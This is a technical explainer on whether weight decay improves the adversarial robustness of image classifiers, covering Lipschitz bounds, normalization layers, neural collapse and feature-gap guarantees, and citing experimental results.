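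Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give a version that needs only one constant $L$ for the whole list of logits. A perturbation $\delta$ moves this list by at most $L\|\delta\|$. In the worst case, the correct logit falls by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt{2}$ and one rival rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. The guaranteed distance is therefore the logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, which is 0.35 for a margin of 6 and $L = 12$.

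### Multiplying the layers together

These guarantees all require the Lipschitz constant, which is generally intractable to compute exactly for a deep network. The standard substitute is a bound built layer by layer.

Feed two inputs into a layer with weight matrix $W$. The offsets cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so the outputs differ by $W$ times the difference between the inputs. The largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector is its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which equals its largest singular value. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions.) The ReLU step, which replaces negative values with zero, never moves two points further apart. If the first layer stretches a difference at most twofold and the second at most threefold, the two together stretch it at most sixfold. For a network with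 $n$ layers, this gives the bound in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field:

$$L \;\le\; \|W_1\|_2 \times \|W_2\|_2 \times \cdots \times \|W_n\|_2$$

For the difference between two logits, the last factor becomes $\|w_c - w_j\|$, the distance between the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes. If the first two layers each have a spectral norm of 2 and this distance is 3, the bound is $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$.

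The product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, partly because layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4. But without a ReLU between them, the two layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

The ReLU step also loosens the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound assumes only that the non-linear step never increases distances, and does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a one-input network that computes $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$ has two layers, each with a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. The function equals $|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. If the network used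 absolute values instead of ReLU, it would compute $2|x|$ and reach the bound.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the slack by computing a lower and an upper limit on the true constant. The upper limit is the product bound. The lower limit is the largest spectral norm, across the training examples, of the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. In a toy problem with two inputs, the limits were 136 and 389, and a dense search over a million points gave 144. The constant was close to the lower limit because the function changes fastest near the decision boundary, which passes close to the training points. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the gap between the limits was about 40 orders of magnitude.

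A guarantee that uses the product bound is therefore useless for a network like ResNet50. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times too large even for a small convolutional network without regularization. If weight decay lowers the product bound a thousandfold in a deep network, the true Lipschitz constant may fall by much less.

### What the penalty controls

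Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. For one layer this is the square of the *Frobenius norm* $\|W\|_F$, and it also equals the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value, so

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \|W\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt{r}\,\|W\|_2$$

where $r$ is the number of singular values that are not zero. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023), a paper about image generators, uses the Frobenius norm as a stand-in for the spectral norm on these grounds, and so treats weight decay as a way of minimising the Lipschitz constant.

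The argument extends to a whole network. Let $S$ be the sum of all squared weights over $n$ layers. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms is largest when every layer has an equal share of $S$, and therefore

$$L \;\le\; \left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^{n/2}$$

With three layers and $S = 12$, the Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 8. Halving every weight reduces $S$ to 3 and this upper limit to 1. So weight decay lowers an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, and the limit falls faster in a deeper network as the weights shrink.

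However, weight decay is an imprecise way to limit how much a matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with a single non-zero singular value of 3 and a matrix with nine singular values of 1 both have a penalty of 9, but only the first can stretch a vector, by up to a factor of three. Weight decay also shrinks all singular values by the same fraction, including small ones that don't affect the maximum stretch. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes a variant that shrinks only singular values above a chosen threshold.

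Measurements support the claim that weight decay lowers the Lipschitz constant, at least in modest networks. Without it, training tends to raise the constant. In one of Khromov and Singh's experiments, with 256 hidden units and no regularization, the lower limit grew 63-fold during training and the upper limit 66-fold. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), stronger weight decay (larger $\lambda$) gave smaller constants and higher *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack up to a given size.

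Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, measured the Jacobian directly, in a part of their study devoted to networks without normalization. They trained two image classifiers with and without weight decay. One optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. The other was K-FAC, which also adjusts each step to an estimate of curvature. They report the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the end of training:

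| Network and optimiser | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, SGD | 564 | 142 |
| VGG16, K-FAC | 498 | 51 |
| ResNet32, SGD | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| ResNet32, K-FAC | 2,115 | 64 |

Since these are squares, the Jacobian itself shrank by a factor of 2.0 in VGG16 and 1.6 in ResNet32 under SGD, and by 3.1 and 5.7 under K-FAC. This is better evidence than a fall in the product bound, because the Jacobian describes how the trained network actually responds to small changes in its input.

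Weight decay did little to tighten the global bound. In Hein and Andriushchenko's networks with one hidden layer, the guarantee from the global bound averaged 69% of that from their local bound on MNIST without regularization, and 68% with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it averaged 22% without regularization and 24% with weight decay. The global bounds already look loose with one hidden layer, and Hein and Andriushchenko expected them to be too coarse to be useful in deep networks.

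### Halving every weight

A smaller Jacobian does not by itself mean a larger adversarial distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network without offsets, the logits equal the Jacobian multiplied by the image. Scaling down the Jacobian therefore shrinks the logits and the margin between them by the same factor.

Take a three-layer ReLU network without offsets and halve all of its weights after training. The first layer's output halves. The second layer receives half the input and has half the weights, so its output falls to a quarter, and the logits fall to an eighth. Suppose that there are two classes and that the network started with the margin and constant used above:

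| | Original weights | Halved weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 6 | 0.75 |
| Lipschitz constant of the logit difference | 12 | 1.5 |
| Guaranteed distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence in the correct class | 99.8% | 68% |

The network is now eight times smoother by the Lipschitz measure and much less confident, but the decision boundary has not moved. The true adversarial distance therefore stays the same, and so does the guarantee. Adding offsets makes no difference in principle, since halving the first layer's offsets, quartering the second's and dividing the third's by eight gives the same result.

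As with a linear classifier, weight decay can still help by leading training to a different boundary. Tanay and Griffin extend their linear analysis to deep networks with two classes by writing the score as

$$s(x) = \|\nabla_x s\| \, d(x)$$

Here $d(x)$ estimates the distance from the image to the boundary by treating the network as linear around the image, and $\nabla_x s$ is the score's gradient, or how fast the score changes with each pixel. The size of the gradient takes the place of $\|w\|$ in a linear classifier, except that it varies from image to image. Weight decay keeps it small, so extra distance still lowers the loss for images that the network already classifies correctly.

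With more than two classes, they compare weight decay to raising the *temperature* of the softmax, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. In the example, halving the weights has the same effect on the probabilities as a temperature of 8. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and it flattens out as the network becomes confident. Raising the margin by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.0025 times that amount at 99.8% confidence, and by 0.32 times that amount at 68%. By lowering confidence, weight decay therefore lets correctly classified images keep influencing the boundary.

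Raising the temperature alone would not have the same lasting effect, because the weights could grow until the logits were eight times larger and the probabilities were as extreme as before. Weight decay discourages this growth by penalizing large weights.

The temperature argument explains how weight decay could move a deep network's boundary away from the data, but it doesn't show that this happens. The distance formula is exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradient can change between the image and the boundary. As a result, $d(x)$ may greatly overstate the true distance, and training can increase $d(x)$ without increasing the true distance. Tanay and Griffin report that in their experience weight decay helps less as models become more non-linear. They leave open whether this is a fundamental obstacle or could be overcome by controlling the scale of the logits better.

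### Normalization layers

All of this assumes that smaller weights give smaller outputs, which isn't true in many networks because *batch normalization* cancels the change in scale. During training, it subtracts the mean of a unit's values over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds a second learned number. If the unit's incoming weights double, its values, their mean and their standard deviation all double, so the normalized result is unchanged.

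Multiplying the weights that feed into batch normalization by any positive number leaves the network's function and its ordinary loss the same. As *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (Van Laarhoven, 2017) points out, the weight decay penalty can therefore shrink towards zero without making the function any simpler, and changing $\lambda$ does not change which functions give the lowest loss. The same is true of *layer normalization*, which uses the mean and standard deviation over all units in a layer for a single image, if one rescales the layer's whole weight matrix.

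After training, batch normalization uses a fixed $\sigma$ estimated from the training data, so it multiplies each unit's value by $\gamma/\sigma$. Suppose a layer's weights have a spectral norm of 2, and every unit has $\sigma = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$. Together, the weights and the normalization can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $2/4 = 0.5$. If training had ended with weights half as large in the same directions, $\sigma$ would be 2 and the factor would still be $1/2$. The spectral norm of the weights alone therefore does not determine how smooth the layer is. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues include the normalization step in their bound, and they note that batch normalization otherwise cancels penalties on the weights.

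Weight decay still affects training in these networks, by a different route. If a normalized unit's weight vector is ten times longer, the gradient of the loss is ten times smaller. A step of a given length also turns a vector ten times longer through only a tenth of the angle. The direction of the weights, which is all that matters, thus changes a hundred times more slowly. Van Laarhoven expresses this as an *effective learning rate*,

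$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. With it, the weights stay shorter and training keeps making larger changes.

In van Laarhoven's simplified model of late training under SGD, weight growth and decay balance when $\|w\|$ is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. The effective learning rate is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. In experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, which fits the model well. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the effect of $\lambda$ on test error almost disappeared, except at very large values.

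Zhang and colleagues tested this even more directly, using ResNet32 on CIFAR-100. Weight decay improved accuracy on new images, and nearly all of the gain came from applying it to the layers with batch normalization, where in principle it should have had no effect. They then trained a network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled the weights of every normalized layer to the length they had at the same point in a network trained with weight decay. This rescaling changed the network's effective learning rate but not its predictions. It recovered almost all of the gain in accuracy, and adding weight decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

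The last layer usually has no normalization after it, so the penalty shrinks the logits, which acts like raising the softmax temperature. In layers followed by normalization, small weights do not imply a small Lipschitz constant. A higher effective learning rate makes training noisier and may lead to a different, possibly smoother function, but the product bound gives no reason to expect a smoother one. These experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images, so they do not show whether the networks are more robust.

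### Flatness over the weights

The learning rate $\eta$ also limits how sharply the loss can curve around the trained weights. *Sharpness* is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ with one weight $w$, the sharpness is $a$, and each gradient step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta a$. If $a$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. In real networks, sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then oscillates around that value.

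Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied how weight decay alters this pattern. They trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images to compute each gradient. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every type of network they tried. In a fully connected network with $\eta = 0.02$ and a decay strength of 0.02, sharpness settled at about 80, below the 99.98 that simple theory predicts. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached the usual level, but weight decay damped the oscillations around it.

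Weight decay can make the loss flatter over the weights, at least in small networks, but this is weak evidence about adversarial examples because flatness can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, a network with one input and two weights could compute $w_2 \max(w_1 x, 0)$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output for every $x$, so the same perturbations work against both versions. But changing $w_2$ affects the second version's output ten times as much, and with a squared-error loss the curvature in that direction is a hundred times greater.

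Flatness over the weights is connected to smoothness over the images through the first layer. Changing an image $x$ by $\delta$ has the same effect on the first layer's output as instead changing that layer's weights by a matrix of Frobenius norm $\|W_1\delta\|/\|x\|$. So if the loss on one image is very sensitive to small changes in its pixels, it must also be sensitive to certain small changes in those weights. But sharpness measures how the average loss over the training set responds to a single change to the weights. An attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image, so the average loss can be fairly flat even when every image has an adversarial example close by.

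## Does weight decay make class clusters denser and further apart?

On training images, more weight decay usually reduces the spread within each class relative to the distance between classes, up to a point. Too much weight decay stops the clusters from forming properly. In some networks, the clusters tighten without moving apart. There is much less evidence about new images, the kind attackers normally alter.

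### Measuring a cluster

Raw distances in feature space are misleading because they depend on the scale of the features. Suppose the features of a class have a spread (standard deviation) of 2, and the mean of the neighbouring class is 10 units away. Halving every feature vector reduces the spread to 1 and the gap to 5, but the ratio of spread to gap is still 0.2. If the last layer's weights also double, the network's predictions don't change. Weight decay tends to shrink features, so a study that reported only the spread would probably find denser clusters even if this ratio stayed the same.

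Researchers therefore compare two variances. The *within-class variance* is the average squared distance from a feature vector to the mean of its class. The *between-class variance* is the average squared distance from a class mean to the *global mean*, the average of all the class means. With only the two classes above, each class mean is 5 units from the global mean, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 4/25 = 0.16. After the halving, the ratio is 1/6.25, also 0.16.

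Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, gives a more refined version for $C$ classes:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class means around the global mean, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. This version counts spread only in directions where the class means differ, since spread in other directions can't make two classes overlap. Its values are not directly comparable with those of the simple ratio.

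Either ratio can fall because the clusters tighten or because the class means move apart. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) isolates density by using a rescaled within-class variance that is not divided by the between-class variance. The measure of separation is the cosine of the angle between two class means as seen from the global mean. It is 1 when the means lie in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they lie in opposite directions. The cosine does not depend on length, so feature length has to be measured separately.

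### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image collections. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. During this late phase, the features and the last layer's weights moved towards a very regular arrangement, which they named *neural collapse*. It has four properties:

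- *Vanishing spread.* The features of each class shrink towards their class mean, so the within-class variance becomes negligible next to the between-class variance.
- *Even spacing.* Seen from the global mean, all class means are equally long, and every pair meets at the same angle, the widest that all pairs can have at once.
- *Alignment.* The last layer's weight vector for a class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
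- *Nearest mean.* The network assigns an image to the class whose mean is closest to the image's features.

The widest possible angle follows from a short calculation. Scale the $C$ centred class means to length 1. Since they are equally long and centred, they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between any two of them, and setting this to zero gives

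$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With three classes, the angle between any two is 120 degrees. With ten, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000 the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a *simplex equiangular tight frame*, or simplex for short. Once a network reaches it, no training technique can widen the angles further, so the classes can become better separated only if the clusters tighten.

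Real networks approach this state to very different degrees. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the variance ratio was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, where features varied as much within classes as between them.

All 480 networks used weight decay, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ on ImageNet and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ elsewhere. The study therefore shows that dense, evenly spaced clusters form in ordinary training, but it can't show how much weight decay contributes to them.

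### Features as free variables

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in a simplified model that leaves out the images and all the layers except the last. In this *unconstrained feature model*, the optimiser can set each training example's feature vector to anything it likes. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied the problem

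$$\min_{W,H,b}\; \frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}(Wh_{c,i}+b,\,c) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

where $h_{c,i}$ is the feature vector of example $i$ in class $c$, $H$ collects all these vectors, and CE is the usual training loss, known as *cross-entropy*. They proved that every best solution is a fully collapsed one, as long as the classes are equally large and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. With at least one more dimension, the problem has no other local minima, so training cannot settle permanently in a worse valley.

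The penalty on features removes the spread within a class. Suppose the features have two coordinates and the last layer uses only the first. Two examples of the same class sit at $(3, 2)$ and $(3, -2)$, each with a squared length of 13. Moving both to their mean, $(3, 0)$, leaves the logits unchanged but cuts each squared length to 9. Spread in the first coordinate doesn't lower the average loss either, because cross-entropy is convex, so the loss at the average of two feature vectors is never higher than the average of their two losses. Replacing the features of a class by their mean therefore always lowers the penalised loss. Without the penalty, spread in the second coordinate would not affect the loss, so minimising the loss would not require removing it.

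In this model, however, a stronger penalty does not give better clusters, because the best arrangement has the same shape for every positive $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$. Larger values only shrink the simplex, until eventually the lowest-loss solution sets everything to zero. If more weight decay improves clusters in practice, it must do so because real training does not reach the best solution.

### From free features to real networks

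Ordinary weight decay directly penalises only the weights, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it also penalises the features indirectly, because the sizes of the weights in all the layers together limit the size of the features when the inputs are bounded. They trained ResNet18 with the usual penalty on all weights and, separately, with a penalty on only the features and last layer. The two methods produced similar collapse and comparable accuracy.

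This argument needs adjusting for normalization layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. If batch normalization comes directly before the last layer, its learned multipliers $\gamma$ set the length of the features, so the penalty has to act on $\gamma$ to affect that length.

A more basic objection is that a model without images can't explain how a network turns different pictures of a cat into nearly the same feature vector. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* and prove that neural collapse occurs in complete networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and a squared-error loss. Their networks end in at least two linear layers, with no non-linear step between them.

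In their proof, weight decay *balances* these layers. If two layers have a single weight each, weights of 4 and 1 multiply the input by 4 and have a penalty of 17. Weights of 2 and 2 also multiply it by 4 but have a penalty of 8, so weight decay favours the balanced pair. With full matrices, balance means that the second-to-last layer produces almost nothing in directions that don't affect the last layer's output, like the second coordinate in the example above. If the training error is also low, all examples of a class have almost the same output. Their features must then be almost the same too, because they can hardly differ without changing the output.

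The proofs require the first layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples (60,000 for the full MNIST training set), and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. Proving that clusters become evenly spaced requires more assumptions than proving that they become dense. For even spacing, the network must either come close to the lowest possible penalised loss or fit the data almost perfectly while remaining stable at a large learning rate.

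### Changing the amount of weight decay

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, offer a reason why the strength of the penalty should matter when training is unfinished. They consider a network with batch normalization before the last layer whose penalised loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For most classes, the average cosine between two features of the same class is then at least

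$$1 - O\Big((C/\lambda)^{O(C)}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

and a similar formula limits the cosine between features of different classes. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, a larger $\lambda$ guarantees tighter and better separated clusters.

As in the temperature argument, the loss flattens at high confidence, so long features can have a low loss even if they are poorly arranged. For example, in a two-class problem, a well-aligned feature might have a logit margin of 20 and a badly aligned one of the same length a margin of 10. Their losses are about 0.000000002 and 0.00005, so improving the second barely reduces the loss. If weight decay shrinks the margins to 4 and 2, the losses become 0.018 and 0.127, and improving the second reduces the loss much more. A network can then get close to the minimum loss only if its features are well arranged. This guarantee is weak when there are many classes, though,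 because $C$ also appears in the exponent.

Pan and Cao tested the prediction with $\lambda$ between about $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$. In networks with batch normalization trained on artificial data with four classes, the lowest within-class cosine rose and the highest between-class cosine fell as $\lambda$ increased, as predicted. VGG networks with batch normalization showed broadly the same pattern on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without batch normalization, increasing weight decay had an unstable effect or made the clusters worse. Weight decay therefore tightens clusters most reliably in networks with batch normalization, which are not the networks where it most reliably limits the response to a changed pixel.

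On ImageNet32, a collection of small images in 1,000 classes, density and separation also did not always improve together. More weight decay improved both in a ResNet. In two VGG networks, the within-class cosine rose with $\lambda$, as predicted, but the between-class cosine rose as well, so each class became more compact while different classes pointed in more similar directions. Pan and Cao suggest that with so many classes, the details of optimisation matter more than their bound.

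*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments. They trained about 3,900 networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varying the weight decay, learning rate, momentum and optimiser. Larger weight decay generally gave stronger collapse, as long as the network could still fit the training data. Momentum also mattered, since two networks with the same weight decay but different momentum reached almost the same training loss with clearly different degrees of collapse.

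The way an optimiser applies the penalty also mattered. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. In *coupled* weight decay, the penalty's gradient is part of what Adam divides. AdamW uses *decoupled* weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly and leaves the gradient alone. Zhao and colleagues report these results, in which lower numbers mean stronger collapse:

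| Training run | Spread within classes | Uneven spacing | Misalignment with last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, standard settings | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, standard settings | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Adam, best-aligned run | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW, best-aligned run | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With standard settings, AdamW produced looser and less evenly spaced clusters. The best-aligned AdamW run had tighter and more even clusters than the best-aligned Adam run, but the last layer's weights still did not line up with them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW fails to produce neural collapse, which is correct if neural collapse requires all the properties together. The first two columns are the relevant ones for the claim about robustness, and they show that networks trained with decoupled weight decay can still form very good clusters.

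They also kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and gradually moved it from the decoupled to the coupled form. Spacing and alignment improved steadily while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network's features are arranged.

More weight decay does not help indefinitely. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, using Adam with coupled decay. The networks trained with cross-entropy for 200 passes through the data (*epochs*) and then with a squared-error loss. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once its within-class variance fell below 1% of its between-class variance:

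| Weight decay λ | Runs that collapsed | Average epoch of collapse | Feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 380 | 1.04 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 290 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 297 | 1.08 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | never | – |

Raising $\lambda$ from the lowest value made collapse happen sooner. At the highest value, the ratio plateaued at about 3%. Papyan and colleagues used the same value with SGD on MNIST and did observe collapse, so how much weight decay is too much depends on the rest of the training set-up.

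The experiment also shows why raw distances are a poor measure. In the baseline run, the average feature length fell from about 27 early in training to 1.06 at collapse. This alone would have shrunk every distance in feature space 25-fold without improving the ratio. Weight decay was not the only cause of the shrinkage, since the squared-error loss has targets of 0 and 1 and penalises larger outputs.

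### Collapse without weight decay

Clusters can also form without an explicit penalty. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can push the cross-entropy towards zero just by scaling up its logits. Kothapalli explains that infinitely many arrangements can approach zero loss this way, so the loss alone does not single out the simplex, though the path that training takes can still favour it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a 2021 result by Ji and colleagues, who showed in theory and experiments that free features collapse without weight decay under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

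In practice this may take too long to matter. With cross-entropy and SGD, the gradients of the last layer's class vectors add up to zero. Without weight decay, the sum of the class vectors therefore stays at its random starting value throughout training, whereas in a perfect simplex it would be zero. Zhao and colleagues proved that weight decay shrinks this sum exponentially. Without decay, the sum becomes negligible only if the individual vectors grow much longer than it. In their experiments, which mostly ran for 200 epochs, strong collapse appeared only with weight decay, although they don't rule out that longer training would eventually produce it without decay.

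Even with a weight penalty, collapse can be slow. When Rupa trained with weight decay and cross-entropy alone, the within-class variance was still more than 7% of the between-class variance after 600 epochs, even though the network had classified every training image correctly since epoch 10.

### Clusters of new images

Nearly all of these measurements use training images, and the theory explains little about other images. In the unconstrained feature model, features exist only for the training examples. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), which introduced the model under that name, acknowledges that the model cannot generalise to a test set. Zhu and colleagues found collapse even in networks trained on random labels. Such a network has dense, well-separated training clusters, but these don't reflect anything in the images, so a new image could land in any of them.

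With real labels, the gap is smaller but still substantial. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. In several other settings, stronger collapse on the training set was associated with worse performance on new data.

Ordinary mistakes are enough to prevent collapse on a test set. Suppose that a ten-class network's training means form a perfect simplex and every test image lands exactly on one of them. If 10% of the images land on the wrong mean, spread evenly over the other nine classes, the within-class variance of the test features is 27% of the between-class variance. If 1% do, it is 2%. Even if stronger weight decay tightened the training clusters, these figures would fall only if it also reduced the number of mistakes.

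### Evidence from soft labels

Park and colleagues made some of the most direct measurements of clusters and attacks together in their study of soft-label techniques. *Label smoothing* moves some probability, 10% in their study, from the correct class to all classes equally. *Mixup* blends two training images and their labels, and *CutMix* pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels to match.

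Soft labels, like weight decay, discourage large logits. Raising the correct logit always lowers the loss with ordinary labels, but with 10% smoothing over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 9, and a larger gap raises it. Long feature vectors therefore do less to reduce the loss.

For each network, Park and colleagues measured the size of the features (the root mean square of their entries) and their alignment, meaning the cosine between a feature vector and the point in feature space where the loss for its class is lowest. They attacked the networks with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which shifts every pixel by about 3% of its range. These are their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet's validation images:

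| Training | Feature size | Alignment | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.27 | 67.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.29 | 0.32 | 61.6% |
| Mixup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 55.0% |
| CutMix | 0.20 | 0.38 | 55.2% |

All three techniques shortened the feature vectors and made the attack less successful. Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to tighter clustering around the class centres. They argue that a shorter feature vector has to point more accurately at its class centre to reach the same confidence, and that the attack then pushes it towards the origin instead of sideways into another class. Within a single network, images whose feature vectors were better aligned with their class centres were harder to attack.

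The comparison between networks fits this explanation less well. Mixup reduced attack success by 12 points without improving average alignment, whereas label smoothing improved alignment but reduced attack success by less than half as much. Swin-T, which has a quite different design, showed a similar mismatch. CutMix gave better alignment than Mixup (0.51 compared with 0.46), but the attack succeeded more often (77.1% compared with 71.9%). Clustering therefore can't be the only cause, and feature size doesn't explain the results either, since label smoothing and Mixup produced features of almost the same size. Mixup also changes the training images, and Park and colleagues cite earlier work showing that minimising its loss approximately minimises an upper limit on the loss under attack.

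Shortening a feature vector mostly lowers the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. Park and colleagues moved correctly classified features towards the origin in 100 equal steps, and for ResNet50 on ImageNet the prediction changed, on average, only at the end. Each class therefore occupies a cone-shaped region with its tip near the origin. They also found that networks with shorter features tended to have features that moved less under the same attack. Both findings are what one would expect if regularization partly just rescales feature space.

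The attack, FGSM, was also weak. It takes a single step, and if that step leads towards the origin, it only lowers the network's confidence, whereas PGD takes several steps and can change direction. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that PGD can reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 0%. Its PGD attacks used ten steps with the same perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR images. The fall in FGSM success from 67% to 55% could therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

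Park and colleagues trained all their ImageNet networks using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0005, so all the differences between those networks come from the soft labels. Their results make it plausible that limiting the size of features can change how clusters form, but don't show what more weight decay would have done.

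## Does a wide gap between clusters force larger perturbations?

A wide gap between clusters in feature space forces an attacker to make larger changes to an image only if the network doesn't turn small pixel changes into large feature changes. In experiments, tiny perturbations fooled networks with almost perfect clusters, and some robust networks had much looser clusters.

### The feature-gap bound

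Write $\Phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$. The last layer is linear, so the boundary with a rival class $k$ is flat in feature space. Leaving out the offsets, the distance from $\Phi(x)$ to that boundary is

$$\frac{(w_c - w_k)\cdot\Phi(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|}$$

The feature gap is the smallest of these distances over all the rivals. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, proved a bound that connects it to the adversarial distance in the L2 norm:

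$$\text{adversarial distance} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{feature gap}}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\,\|\nabla\Phi(y)\|_2}$$

Here $\nabla\Phi(y)$ is the Jacobian of the feature map at an input $y$, and its spectral norm is the most that the layers before the last can stretch a very small change to $y$. As in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound, this one involves only inputs within a radius $R$ of the image, and the guarantee can't exceed $R$. The reasoning is also the same, except that it applies to the features, which must move at least the width of the gap to change the prediction.

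Hein and Andriushchenko divide a logit difference by the largest gradient of that difference. The logit difference equals the distance to the boundary times $\|w_c - w_k\|$. The gradient contains the same factor, which cancels, so the size of the last layer's weights doesn't affect the guarantee, although their direction does. Halving every feature vector has no effect either, because it halves both the distance to the boundary and how much the network stretches input changes. The penalty Yang and colleagues derived from the bound therefore limits the stretching, not the length of the features.

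Consider two networks that classify the same image:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature gap | 10 | 2 |
| Largest stretch | 100 | 4 |
| Guaranteed adversarial distance | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Network A has a gap five times wider but a guarantee five times weaker. This doesn't prove that A is easier to fool, because the bound is only a lower limit. Suppose A receives two-pixel images, leaves the first pixel unchanged and multiplies the second by 100. If the boundary lies 10 units away along the first feature, the attacker has to change the first pixel by 10, but if it lies 10 units away along the second, changing the second pixel by 0.1 is enough. The gap is 10 and the largest stretch is 100 in both cases, yet the true distances differ by a factor of 100. Comparing the robustness of two networks therefore requires attacking them or computing tighter bounds.

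### The same clusters with different boundaries
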